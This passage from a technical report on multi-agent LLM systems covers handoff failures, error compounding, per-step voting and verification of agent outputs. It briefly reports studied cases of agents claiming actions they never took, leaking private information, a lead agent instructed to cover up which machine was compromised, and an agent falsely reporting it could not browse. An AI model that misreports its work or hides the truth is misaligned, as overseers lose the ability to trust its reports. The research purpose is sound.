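| Incomplete or ambiguous replies | 94 | 98 | 32 | 59 |

With the large catalogue, performance fell most on simple tasks, plausibly because the right agent is hard to find among 200 similar ones, and a task that needs only one or two agents has few others to make up for a missed one. But the scenarios also differed between catalogue sizes, so the experiment can't isolate that cause. The results for 200 agents have margins of error of up to 30 points either way. The measure also ignores false or irrelevant additions to an answer, and these would matter a great deal in an exceptions report.

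The plan-first system was more selective about which agents it called, but it used more tokens. With 200 agents and no Task Manager, it used about 164,000 tokens per event, compared with 66,000 for ReAct. The Task Manager had clearer benefits. Compared with handling events in order of arrival, it cut the average wait for high-priority events from 305 seconds to 79 in the plan-first system and from 107 to 56 in the ReAct system. Simulated agents answer faster than real ones, so the relative savings are more informative than the seconds. On events that concerned the same underlying problem, the Task Manager raised mean completeness from 35% to 56% in the plan-first system and from 34% to 57% in the ReAct system. The plan-first system's median was near 75%, but a minority of cases failed badly and lowered the mean.

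### What gets lost in a handoff

Some handoffs fail because of format. An early version of Strehlow, Küster and colleagues' *SAGE* (2026), a system that lets models call company tools, treated any reply it could not parse as the final answer. If a model added a friendly sentence to a correctly chosen tool request, the run could end before the tool was called.

A lost constraint is harder to spot because every message looks fine. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a coordinator processing a customer's discount asked a legal specialist agent whether an official review existed. The specialist replied with a record number and a conditional approval, which limited price protection to 12 months and capped renewal increases at 7%. The coordinator received this correct answer but never passed it on to the agent in charge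 of the customer database, so the final entry lacked the limits, the evidence and the decision.

An agent can also mention an exception in its text but leave it out of the field that matters. In a simulated security incident, an analyst told the lead it had evidence that the compromised machine was "vpn-gw-2". The lead, which had private instructions to cover up the truth, had contained "vpn-gw-1" and refused to change it. The analyst explained the conflict in its written account but still entered "vpn-gw-1" in the field for the contained machine. Similarly, a worker processing an invoice could note "supplier's bank details changed last week" in a comment but set the status to "matched", and the payment step may read only the status.

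### Teams with private information

These last two cases come from a study of more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios. Shekkizhar and colleagues put each agent in its own container with private documents, tools and credentials, and each acted for its own person or organisation. Agents could list their peers, send messages, wait for replies and submit a final result. In some scenarios the agents shared a goal, as in legal work, while in others their interests were partly or wholly opposed, as in contract negotiations. The agents ran on recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. The researchers checked what each agent did in its container, whether the final result was correct, and how the agent behaved towards the others.

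They sorted the failures into 20 types in four groups:

- **Discovery and delegation.** Agents mostly contacted a peer when the task named what that peer held, and often ignored the directory otherwise.
- **Grounding and consistency.** Agents acted on a wrong picture of what others held, or filed records that disagreed. One lead agent in an antitrust case listed an expert report as "not provided" when a colleague it had never contacted had it.
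- **Verification.** Agents relied on unchecked claims, or noticed a contradiction and did nothing about it.
- **Conduct and fidelity.** Agents claimed to have done things they hadn't, leaked private information, or broke the rules of the task.

The researchers found no run in which an agent checked a peer's factual claim against a source, although agents sometimes redid calculations. In one dispute over a parcel, an escrow platform noticed that the buyer and seller had given different tracking numbers but still accepted the seller's claim about the destination postcode. The seller's own record had a different postcode, which would have entitled the buyer to a refund, but the platform held the money.

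An agent's false claim that it can't do something spreads in the same way. In one test, agents needed the result of the 2026 World Cup final, and only one had web access. Its built-in browsing tool was blocked, so it told the others it couldn't look anything up. It never tried an ordinary command-line request, which worked for another agent in a similar run. The filing agent had no other way to get the result, and the team scored zero.

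The absence of any re-check should be interpreted cautiously. The researchers relied largely on automated tagging to find failures, with people validating the consequential cases, and they acknowledge that the tagging may have missed some. They also ran each company's models in that company's own harness or one suited to them, so the study is better evidence that these failures occur than of how often each model makes them. Even so, it gives designers little reason to assume that a second agent will check the first one's work. When checks did take place, the task's rules enforced them, for example through a program that compared two outputs and rejected a mismatch.

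### When several agents beat one

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using the same tools, prompts and nominal compute budget. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and ranged up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes in this table are relative to the single agent's score.

| Benchmark | Single-agent success | Independent agents | Central orchestrator |
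|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |

Across all benchmarks and team types, using a team instead of a single agent changed performance by an average of −0.3%. Teams did well on financial analysis because one agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings. In PlanCraft, each move changes which moves are possible next. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the item in three turns, while a team assigned separate agents to look up the recipe and check an inventory that every agent could already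 see. Agents that debated one another did best on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%).

Teams also needed more turns than a single agent: 58% more for independent agents, 263% more for debate, 285% more with a central orchestrator and 515% more for the hybrid. A single agent achieved about three times as many successes per token as a centrally orchestrated team. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that all systems used matched reasoning-token budgets, so the turn counts are probably the more reliable measure of overhead.

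In the study's best-known result, independent agents "amplified" errors 17.2 times, debating agents 7.8 times, hybrids 5.1 times and centrally orchestrated teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the record of a run, of the extra work caused by coordination failures, not of the increase in wrong answers. For finished tasks, the corresponding ratios were only about 1.1 to 1.3. Independent agents failed 63.0% of tasks on average, against 53.4% for single agents. They were also used in an unusually weak way, because the component that joined their outputs didn't compare them or take a vote.

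Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. They call this their most robust finding, but the result that passed their strictest test was that tasks with higher single-agent scores tend to have higher scores overall. The evidence for a shrinking benefit from extra agents was only suggestive after correction for multiple comparisons. The table also has exceptions, such as Terminal-Bench, where the single-agent score is below the threshold but a central orchestrator lowered it further. The rule is more useful as a reason to measure the single agent first than as a cut-off.

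Small samples add to the uncertainty. Two of the six benchmarks used 20 tasks per configuration, with margins of error of around 20 points. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) tests teams of up to 16 agents on chained coding tasks for invoices and billing. It reports a margin of error of about 30 points for ten runs of one configuration.

### Good splits and large teams

A team of agents designed for its task can do much better than one designed automatically. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, tested six systems that generate or configure teams automatically. In most tests, these did no better than asking one model the same question five times and taking the majority answer, and some cost ten times as much. Many of the teams had ended up using much the same method at a higher cost. For instance, half of the 14 final designs from one system just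 ran a single prompt three times and combined the answers.

The researchers then built a task that was easy to split. Given a month of share prices and several investors' trades, the system had to work out which investor could reach a profit target first or last. In their hand-designed team, one model call turned the problem into a structured form, ordinary code ran an extraction agent and a calculation agent for each investor in parallel, and code then compared the results to choose the investor. With GPT-5, accuracy rose from 57.0% for the majority vote to 96.5% for this team, at similar cost. Some of that gain must come from letting code do the final comparison, but that is a reasonable design. The invoice job has a similar structure.

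Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents and warned that communication would use up a fixed budget as teams grew. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* attributes earlier systems' poor returns to agents reading unlimited amounts of one another's output, and reports that its own design continues to scale to 128 agents. In *Agensh* (2026), teams using GPT-5.6-Sol had six hours for each of five hard software tasks. The average share of tests passed rose from 19.31% with one agent to 28.78% with 128. On one task, the share rose from 33.89% with one agent to 55.06% with 1,024.

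These results are less direct evidence against small teams than they might seem, because *Agensh* held the time constant, and 128 agents can do far more work in six hours than one can. It shows that a company can get a better result by a deadline if it pays for more agents. It does not show whether spending the same money on one agent with more time would have worked better.

### The case for one agent with full context

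Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that a single agent should be the default when compute is equal. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything a single agent can see, and $M$ the messages that a team produces from $C$. Then

$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P_e(C) \leq P_e(M),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another and $P_e$ is the lowest achievable error rate. The reason is simple. Anyone who has $C$ could write the messages $M$ themselves and then answer in the same way as the team, so having $C$ can't be a disadvantage. A summary may be easier to read than the original, but it can't contain more information about the answer.

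The argument depends on the single agent using its context perfectly. Real models miss details in long or cluttered inputs, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when this gets bad enough. The argument also depends on the team's messages being derived only from $C$. Workers with tools can bring in documents that the single agent hasn't read, although the single agent could in principle fetch them too.

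Tran and Kiela compared one agent with five team designs on questions that require linking several facts, giving each system the same budget of thinking tokens. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and the best team design, a debate, averaged 38.0%. With 100 tokens, the debate led 37.0% to 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela discount that result because the budget left too little room for useful reasoning. At every budget above 100 tokens, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with it, and it used fewer thinking tokens. The experiments used older models without tools, so the results apply more to reasoning over shared information than to work such as searching company records.

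For the invoice job, this favours dividing the invoices among workers without splitting any single invoice. Four hundred invoices with their orders and receiving reports would fill a single agent's context with mostly unrelated details. But an invoice that covers parts of three orders should go to one worker that has all three orders, because three workers with one order each would all report a mismatch.

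## How errors accumulate, and what voting can correct

Suppose a task has $s$ steps and a mistake at any of them ruins the result. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, whatever happened before, it completes the task with probability

$$P = p^s.$$

At $p = 0.99$, the agent gets through 10 steps 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. To finish 1,000 steps 90% of the time, it would have to average no more than one mistake in about 9,500 steps.

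In the invoice job, 400 comparisons at 99% accuracy have a 1.8% chance of all being right. But a wrong match on invoice 12 doesn't affect invoice 13, so a typical run has about four wrong invoices and 396 right ones. In a chain where each step uses the previous result, an early error can affect every later step. If a worker misreads an order number at the start, it fetches the wrong order, compares the invoice with the wrong quantities, and decides on payment from that comparison.

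### How well the formula fits

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran ten open models on 396 tasks in coding, web research and document processing, with 23,392 runs in total. They grouped the tasks by how long a person would need to complete them. In an ordinary ReAct loop, the mean success rate was 76.3% on tasks of up to 5 minutes, 59.8% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours, and 52.1% on longer ones.

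The curve flattens partly because the time a task takes a person is a poor measure of how many steps an agent needs. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a coding task of the same length needs 15 to 25. When partial credit was given, coding scores fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but document processing scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

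Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than $p^s$, but their figures give this little support. They treat a long task as about four short ones. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, so its predicted success rate on long ones is $0.758^4$, or 33.0%, and it completed only 22.2%. But eight of the ten models did better than the same calculation predicts. DeepSeek V3 completed 84.8% of long tasks against a predicted 74.5%, and Mistral 24B completed 62.6% against 29.5%. The factor of four is also a rough assumption, since the long tasks would take a person at least six times as long as the short ones.

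Mittal (2026) counted steps directly in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*. Nine models, most of them now old, worked through synthetic tasks such as tracking several account balances, and a program checked the answers. In 28 of 36 model-task combinations, a geometric curve, the shape that $p^s$ produces, fitted the results better than a straight line or a sudden drop.

The risk rose within a run, though. In long runs, accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third. One task required agents to follow a hidden chain, inspecting each link to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded with 2 or 4 links and succeeded 87% of the time with 8. At a constant error rate, it would have succeeded about 76% of the time with 16 links, but it succeeded only 13% of the time. Each of these figures appears to come from only about 15 runs, but a drop that large is unlikely to be due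 to chance.

An average error rate can also be misleading. Mittal reports a mean per-step reliability of 0.61 and projects 42% success on eight-step tasks, although $0.61^8$ is about 2%. Averaging separate success curves for each model and task could produce a figure like 42%, because the most reliable combinations dominate the average as tasks get longer.

This kind of mixing has complicated a debate about how the risk of failure changes during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent's risk of failure is constant for each minute of human work. Each agent would then have a half-life, and the tasks it completes 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. Ord has since concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on. But in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves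 that curves of success against task length can't show such a decline.

Suppose half of all tasks have a success rate of 0.9 per step and the other half 0.999. Average success is 67% at 10 steps and 55% at 20. The risk per step is constant within each task, but the second ten steps look much safer than the first ten because few of the harder tasks succeed at 20 steps and the easier ones make up most of the successes.

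Zhao also tested whether the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps on their own. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps both versions shared. The longer lists the models had to read caused most of the drop on one model and about half on the other. So $p$ can depend on $s$, and a company can't safely measure $p$ on short tasks and extrapolate to long ones.

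### Mistakes that cause others, and mistakes that agents fix

The risk of error rises partly because a model reads its own earlier mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models the simple task of looking up numbers and keeping a running total. Mistakes already in the input made later mistakes more likely, in large models as well as small ones. The effect disappeared when models reasoned before answering, according to the review of this work in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026).

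Sinha and colleagues also found that performance improved when the model saw only its most recent turns. This works when those turns contain everything needed for the next step, as they do for a running total. Mittal, however, found that shortening the history made success fall faster with task length, perhaps because it removed reasoning the agent still relied on.

Agents also repair some of their mistakes. In *MASIF* (2026), a study of local errors in multi-agent runs, the agent that made the error fixed it in the same turn or the next in 20.3% of cases, and worked around it in another 14.3%. But fixing one error often isn't enough to get the task right. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) looked at business spreadsheet tasks in which an agent had hit at least one error. Among the financial modeling tasks, MiniMax M2.5 fixed at least one error in 47% but finished only 9% correctly. Claude Opus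 4.6 fixed at least one in 50% and finished 45% correctly.

If an agent repairs a fraction $r$ of its mistakes before they matter, the formula becomes

$$P = \bigl(1 - (1-p)(1-r)\bigr)^s.$$

Repairing a fifth of the mistakes raises the chance of completing 1,000 steps at $p = 0.99$ from 0.004% to only 0.03%. The agent would have to repair 99% of its mistakes to reach a 90% chance.

### Taking a vote at every step

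Voting can remove that many errors under the right conditions. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system called MAKER that gives each step to fresh workers, which see only what that step needs. The system collects answers until one has $k$ more votes than any other, then moves to the next step. They call this first-to-ahead-by-$k$ voting.

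To find how reliable such a vote is, take the worst case, in which all wrong workers give the same wrong answer. Consider a series of votes that the right answer wins, with $k+j$ right votes and $j$ wrong ones. Its probability is $p^{k+j}(1-p)^j$. Now turn every right vote into a wrong one and vice versa. This gives a series that the wrong answer wins, with probability $p^j(1-p)^{k+j}$. The series that ends correctly is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as its mirror image, whatever $j$ is. Every possible series has exactly one mirror image, so the same ratio holds for the vote as a whole:

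$$\Pr(\text{step decided correctly}) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

For $s$ steps, this probability is raised to the power $s$. The table shows the results for $p = 0.99$.

| Lead required ($k$) | Wrong decisions per step | Success over 1,000 steps | Success over 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 90.3% | practically 0 |
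| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 99.9% | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99.999% | 99% |

Raising $k$ by one makes wrong decisions about 99 times rarer, so the system can handle a task about 99 times as long with the same reliability. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps $s$, and total model calls grow as $s \ln s$. A step needs about $k/(2p-1)$ votes on average, or 3.06 for a lead of three at $p = 0.99$. The workers for one step can run in parallel, so the extra votes need not add much delay.

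*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves a similar logarithmic law for ordinary plurality votes. The number of votes needed also depends on how much more probability the model gives the right answer than the other answers. Halving that gap quadruples the number of votes needed.

### Why MAKER uses one step per call

A single call could also carry out $m$ steps. Two correct answers then match only if all $m$ steps are correct in both, which happens less often as $m$ grows. In the researchers' model, the vote is between the fully correct answer, with probability $p^m$, and one rival with a single wrong step, with probability $(1-p)p^{m-1}$. The odds between these two are still $p$ to $1-p$, so the required lead hardly changes. But only a fraction $p^{m-1}$ of all answers match either one, and the rest are wasted. The total cost is approximately

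$$\frac{c\,s\,k}{p^{m-1}(2p-1)},$$

where $c$ is the cost of generating one step. At $p = 0.99$, putting 100 steps in each call multiplies the cost by 2.7, and putting 1,000 steps in each call multiplies it by about 23,000.

Such small steps matter less for a more reliable model. At $p = 0.9999$, 100 steps per call add only about 1% to the cost, and the system has far fewer handoffs. The exponential growth also assumes that whole answers have to match. If the orchestrator compared answers one step at a time, it could use the correct parts of a partly wrong answer.

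### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The solver must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20} - 1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. The system made every move correctly. It used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason at length before it answers, and required a lead of three votes.

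Before the full run, the researchers estimated each model's error rate on random moves and chose GPT-4.1-mini, which had the lowest expected total cost of the commercial models. In two passes over 10,000 moves, it never got the same move wrong twice. This mattered as much as its low error rate, because a vote corrects a mistake only if other workers don't repeat it.

MAKER also discards suspect answers before counting votes. In the full run, these were answers that exceeded 750 tokens or broke the required format. The error rate was about 0.1% for short answers but about 10% for answers over roughly 700 tokens. Long answers were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. The larger benefit was fewer moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. A parser that tried to repair badly formatted answers left more of these double errors than one that rejected them, apparently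 because formatting mistakes often accompanied confused reasoning. Even so, a few moves had much higher error rates than the rest for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

The researchers gave every worker a strategy that works for any even number of disks, along with the current position and the previous move, so the system did not work out how to solve the puzzle itself. They also decided in advance that each step would be one move. Each move had one correct answer under that strategy, so simple software could compare the votes exactly. The researchers acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle without a language model. The run shows that a model can carry out a very long list of instructions, but it does not test planning.

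Real tasks rarely come with so much supplied. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks in controlled stages and collected more than 3,100 runs from GPT-5 variants and Claude models. As tasks grew longer, planning errors and memory problems, such as forgotten constraints, came to dominate the failures. Voting on each step can't correct a planning error when the plan itself lists the wrong steps.

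Voting also protects only the parts of the work that workers vote on. MAKER's workers voted on both the move and the position that followed it, so each vote covered the information that the next worker received. By contrast, Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had one model work through 196 dependent tool calls to compute a standard file fingerprint, while three workers voted on each piece of arithmetic. The arithmetic was highly reliable. When a run failed, it was usually because the main model had carried a value forward incorrectly, and correcting every worker's arithmetic did not fix such a run.

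### When the usual answer is wrong

Under the voting formula, voting can also make a correct decision less likely. If only 40% of workers get a step right and the others agree on a wrong answer, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of a correct decision to 23%, and requiring a lead of four lowers it to 16%.

One step like this can cancel the benefit of voting everywhere else. If 167 steps are perfectly reliable and one has $p = 0.4$, the average accuracy per step is 99.6%. Putting that average into the formula with $k = 3$ gives nearly certain success, but the actual chance of success is 23%.

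*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbe, 2026) found such steps in a puzzle called Checkers Jumping. A row of red pieces and a row of blue pieces must swap places by sliding into the one empty square or jumping over a single piece of the other colour. With $n$ pieces of each colour, the puzzle takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. As with Hanoi, the researchers gave the model the strategy and asked for one move per call. With more than 11 pieces of each colour, OpenAI's o4-mini failed no matter how many votes each move received. Twelve of each colour need only 168 moves, a tiny fraction of the number in the Hanoi run.

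The two puzzles differ in where errors occur. In Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate stayed below 8% on every move. In Checkers Jumping, most moves had almost no errors, but a few had error rates above 50%. On those moves, the model usually chose the right move but wrote the resulting board incorrectly. For instance, when a red piece joined a long block of red pieces, the model often left one out. This makes the board too short, so an acceptance test that counts squares would catch this mistake.

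### Looking ahead from several starting points

Pushkin and Abbe's method, LEAD, begins with a set of one-step answers from the model. If they all agree, LEAD makes that move. If they disagree, LEAD has the model write out the next eight moves and positions, starting from the current position and also from one or two earlier positions in the run. LEAD discards any sequence from an earlier position that doesn't reproduce the moves already made. Each remaining sequence gives one vote for the current move, and voting continues until one answer leads by three votes.

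The earlier starts help because a move that is hard on its own can be easy as part of a sequence. On the hardest move with 15 pieces of each colour, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started at that move and every time when it started two moves earlier. Writing several moves ahead can also reveal that the model's first answer leads to a contradiction.

The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved by the full method, with three starting points, and by versions that each lack one part.

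| Version | o4-mini, 11 pieces | 12 | 13 | GPT-5.2, 13 pieces | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 96 | 56 | 84 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No moves beyond the current one | 100 | 36 | 24 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No discarding of inconsistent sequences | 96 | 52 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 92 |
| Only the current starting point | 96 | 4 | 0 | 72 | 92 | 60 |

Using several starting points clearly matters most. The smaller differences could be due to chance, since each figure comes from 50 runs at most, and the full method even did better with 13 pieces than with 12.

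LEAD uses more tokens than plain voting, and it still looks ahead only when the initial answers disagree. If 90% of answers for a move contain the same mistake, all 17 answers will agree on it about 17% of the time, and the system will accept it without looking ahead. Pushkin and Abbe encountered this false agreement with GPT-5.2 on the 17-piece puzzle, so they raised the number of initial answers to 70. All 70 would contain the same mistake less than once in a thousand times. LEAD cannot correct a step that the model gets wrong from every starting point.

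### Voters who share a mistake

Running the same model several times gives less independent evidence than the number of votes suggests. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of voting on competition mathematics, uses a standard formula for the effective number of votes:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts. At $\rho = 0.3$, eight attempts count as 2.6. The study tried giving each attempt a different problem-solving strategy to make the errors less alike, and this didn't help.

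Correlation does not always limit accuracy. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the share of situations in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If there are no such situations, correlated votes still converge on the right answer, but more slowly than independent ones. If they make up 2% of cases, the error rate approaches 2%, and collecting more votes will not bring it to zero.

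*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) describes a simple case in which workers sometimes fail together from a common cause. If each worker fails with probability $\varepsilon$ and the correlation between failures is $\rho$, no number of votes can bring the error rate below $\rho\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and $\rho = 0.1$, one step in a thousand still fails. A chain of 1,000 steps then succeeds 37% of the time, compared with 99.9% when votes are independent and voting continues until one answer leads by three.

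Voting among different models may not correct errors, because the models can make the same ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

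Average scores can hide this damage. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested voting with two small models on 198 hard science problems. Voting raised average accuracy slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for the first model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the second. But it lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the problems for the first model and 65.7% for the second. The averages still rose because large gains on a few problems outweighed the losses on most.

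### When voting works

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one at every important step and the workers' errors differ enough for extra votes to help. A company should therefore repeat individual steps many times and look for those where workers keep giving the same wrong answer. It can do this only for steps whose correct answers it already knows, because workers can agree on a wrong answer as well as a right one.

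The software must also detect when two answers are the same. This is easy for a choice between "pay" and "hold" but hard for a written explanation of an exception. Repeated attempts must have no external effects. Three workers can each propose a payment, but the system must make only one payment, after the vote.

Finally, the task has to divide into steps without losing information between them. If each handoff has a one-in-a-million chance of losing something essential, a chain of a million steps succeeds only 37% of the time, even if every vote is correct. But a single agent has more difficulty as its input grows. Anchan and Sen measured this trade-off on a ledger task by comparing a single agent with a series of fresh agents, each handling five transactions. Their model predicted that the fresh agents would do better beyond about 10 transactions, and they did at all three lengths tested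 (20, 50 and 100).

Dividing a task too finely can move errors into the step that combines the results. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) compared five ways to divide a value-added-tax decision among workers. The two broadest divisions produced 49 and 56 wrong runs, the two intermediate ones produced 34 each, and the finest produced 46. In 39 of those 46 runs, the earliest mistake was in the final step, where a worker combined the others' results.

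In the invoice job, voting suits steps such as reading a blurred quantity from a scan, where workers may misread it in different ways. It helps much less in deciding whether "40 reams copier paper" matches "8 cartons office paper". If the model treats a carton as ten reams and this supplier packs five, every worker will probably report a mismatch. More votes would then increase the orchestrator's confidence in the wrong answer. Checking the supplier's catalogue would correct it.

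## What it means to verify a multi-step output

Looking up a carton size in the supplier's catalogue verifies one fact about one invoice. Calling the whole run "verified" can mean any of four broader things, and each can be true while something else is wrong.

| Claim | Invoice run in which it holds | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The plan would reach the goal | The plan fetches orders and receiving reports, compares them with the invoices, looks for duplicates and then pays. | A worker reads a blurred 45 on a receiving report as 50, and the company pays for five units that never arrived. |
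| Each step met its own requirement | Every worker correctly compares its invoices with the purchase orders. | The plan has no step for receiving reports, so nobody notices missing goods. |
| The final state meets the goal condition | The ledger shows one payment for each matching invoice, and the exceptions report lists the rest. | One worker skipped the comparison and paid twenty invoices that happened to match. |
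| The record is authentic | A signed log lists every tool call exactly as it happened. | The log correctly shows that the system paid an invoice against a cancelled order. |

The worker who skipped the comparison left the ledger in the right state but broke the rule that the system may pay only invoices that have passed the match. Someone who inspects only the final ledger would miss this, so they need the trajectory to check the whole specification. If the worker wrote that trajectory, it may list comparisons that never took place.

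### Authentic records

*Verification* can mean checking a system you control or checking someone else's claims about a system they control. *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that the second kind raises technical problems on top of those in the first. A company that runs its own harness can have it log every tool call, so the model can't leave any out, but a company that hires another firm's agents receives only that firm's account.

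A signed log shows whether entries were changed after they were written. The software computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of each entry together with the previous entry's hash, and signs it with a secret key. If somebody deletes entry 40, the later hashes no longer match. But whoever holds the key can still sign a false entry or leave an event out of the log.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for agents that hand work to one another, suggests stronger evidence. An agent can run in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that can show a remote client which code is running before the client sends any data. An agent can also supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a particular program produced a particular output without revealing the data it used. Another program has to check these proofs, and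 *The Ouroboros of ZK* (Firsov and Livshits) argues that researchers should verify that program too.

A proof that a program ran correctly covers only the computation. If a worker enters 50 where the receiving report has 45, a valid proof will show that the program correctly compared the wrong number.

Longer chains of delegation weaken the evidence further. If agent A delegates a task to B, and B delegates part of it to C, A may have no way to observe C. Tomašev and colleagues propose that B check C's work, sign a report on it and send it to A. Their sample report includes "quality score: 0.87". The signature shows that B issued this number but not how B arrived at it, so they suggest that a third party certify B's monitoring. That certification would have to be demanding, because agents can accept one another's claims without checking them, as they did in the study by Shekkizhar and colleagues.

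### What a check needs

A check needs a stated criterion. A verifier can test "the quantity billed does not exceed the quantity received", but "the invoice is in order" is too vague.

Verification also requires evidence from a source other than the worker. A worker may report that it has paid a supplier when it has not, so the verifier should look for the payment in the bank's records. *DelegateEval* (2026), which evaluates platforms that run personal agents, uses concrete deliverables and independent acceptance checks for this purpose.

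Third, someone has to know how often the verifier is wrong in each direction. TPTP's *Trusting the Verifier*, from a project that collects test problems for theorem-proving software, calls a verifier *complete* if it finds every fault and *sound* if it finds only faults. A complete verifier therefore has no false passes, and a sound one has no false alarms. It considers completeness more important. (People who build proof checkers usually use "sound" the other way round, for a checker that never accepts a false proof.)

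The last requirement is that verification be worth the resources it uses. Tomašev and colleagues expect that for short, predictable, low-stakes tasks, the overhead of delegation and verification can exceed the value of the task. They also warn that competing agents will have an incentive to skip resource-intensive checks, so they want these checks to be mandatory for work such as financial transactions.

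### What a verifier's errors do to the results

Suppose a system completes 1,000 runs, of which 800 are correct. A verifier accepts 95% of the correct runs and 30% of the wrong ones. It therefore accepts 760 correct runs and 60 wrong ones, so 7.3% of the 820 accepted runs are wrong. If it accepted only 2% of the wrong runs, 4 of the 764 accepted runs would be wrong, or 0.5%.

In general, if a fraction $q$ of runs is correct, and the verifier accepts a fraction $a$ of correct runs and $f$ of wrong ones, then

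$$\text{wrong share of accepted runs} = \frac{(1-q)f}{qa + (1-q)f}.$$

| Correct runs out of 1,000 | False-pass rate | Correct runs accepted | Wrong runs accepted | Wrong share of accepted runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 30% | 760 | 60 | 7.3% |
| 800 | 2% | 760 | 4 | 0.5% |
| 500 | 30% | 475 | 150 | 24.0% |
| 500 | 2% | 475 | 10 | 2.1% |

The same verifier gives much weaker assurance when the workers are worse. False alarms matter less here. If the 30% verifier accepted every correct run, the share of accepted runs that are wrong would fall only from 7.3% to 7.0%.

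Retries can increase the share of accepted results that are wrong. Suppose the 200 wrong runs come from tasks that the agent always gets wrong, and the orchestrator allows up to five attempts at each task, stopping when one passes. If the verifier judges each attempt independently, it eventually accepts a wrong answer on 83% of those tasks. The system then accepts about 166 wrong results along with nearly all 800 correct ones, and the wrong share rises to 17%.

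If a second verifier with the same error rates also had to approve each run, and the two made their mistakes independently, 18 of the 740 accepted runs would be wrong, or 2.4%. If they made the same mistakes, the second verifier would not change which runs are accepted.

Establishing a low false-pass rate also takes many runs with known outcomes. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%, a company would have to test the verifier on about 149 wrong runs and see no false passes. If the agent is right 80% of the time, it takes about 745 runs to collect that many wrong ones, and someone has to determine the true outcome of each run without relying on the verifier.

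Even a mediocre check can be worth the money, though. In 1,000 runs, the verifier with a 30% false-pass rate stops 140 wrong runs and rejects 40 correct ones. If a wrong run costs $200 to fix and a rejected run costs $10 to repeat, the company saves $26,200, so the check is worth up to about $26 a run.

### When local checks add up

Step-by-step checks can guarantee the whole result if the steps fit together. Let $R_i$ be what step $i$ requires before it starts, and $Q_i$ what its check guarantees when it ends. For $n$ steps in sequence, the goal $G$ follows if

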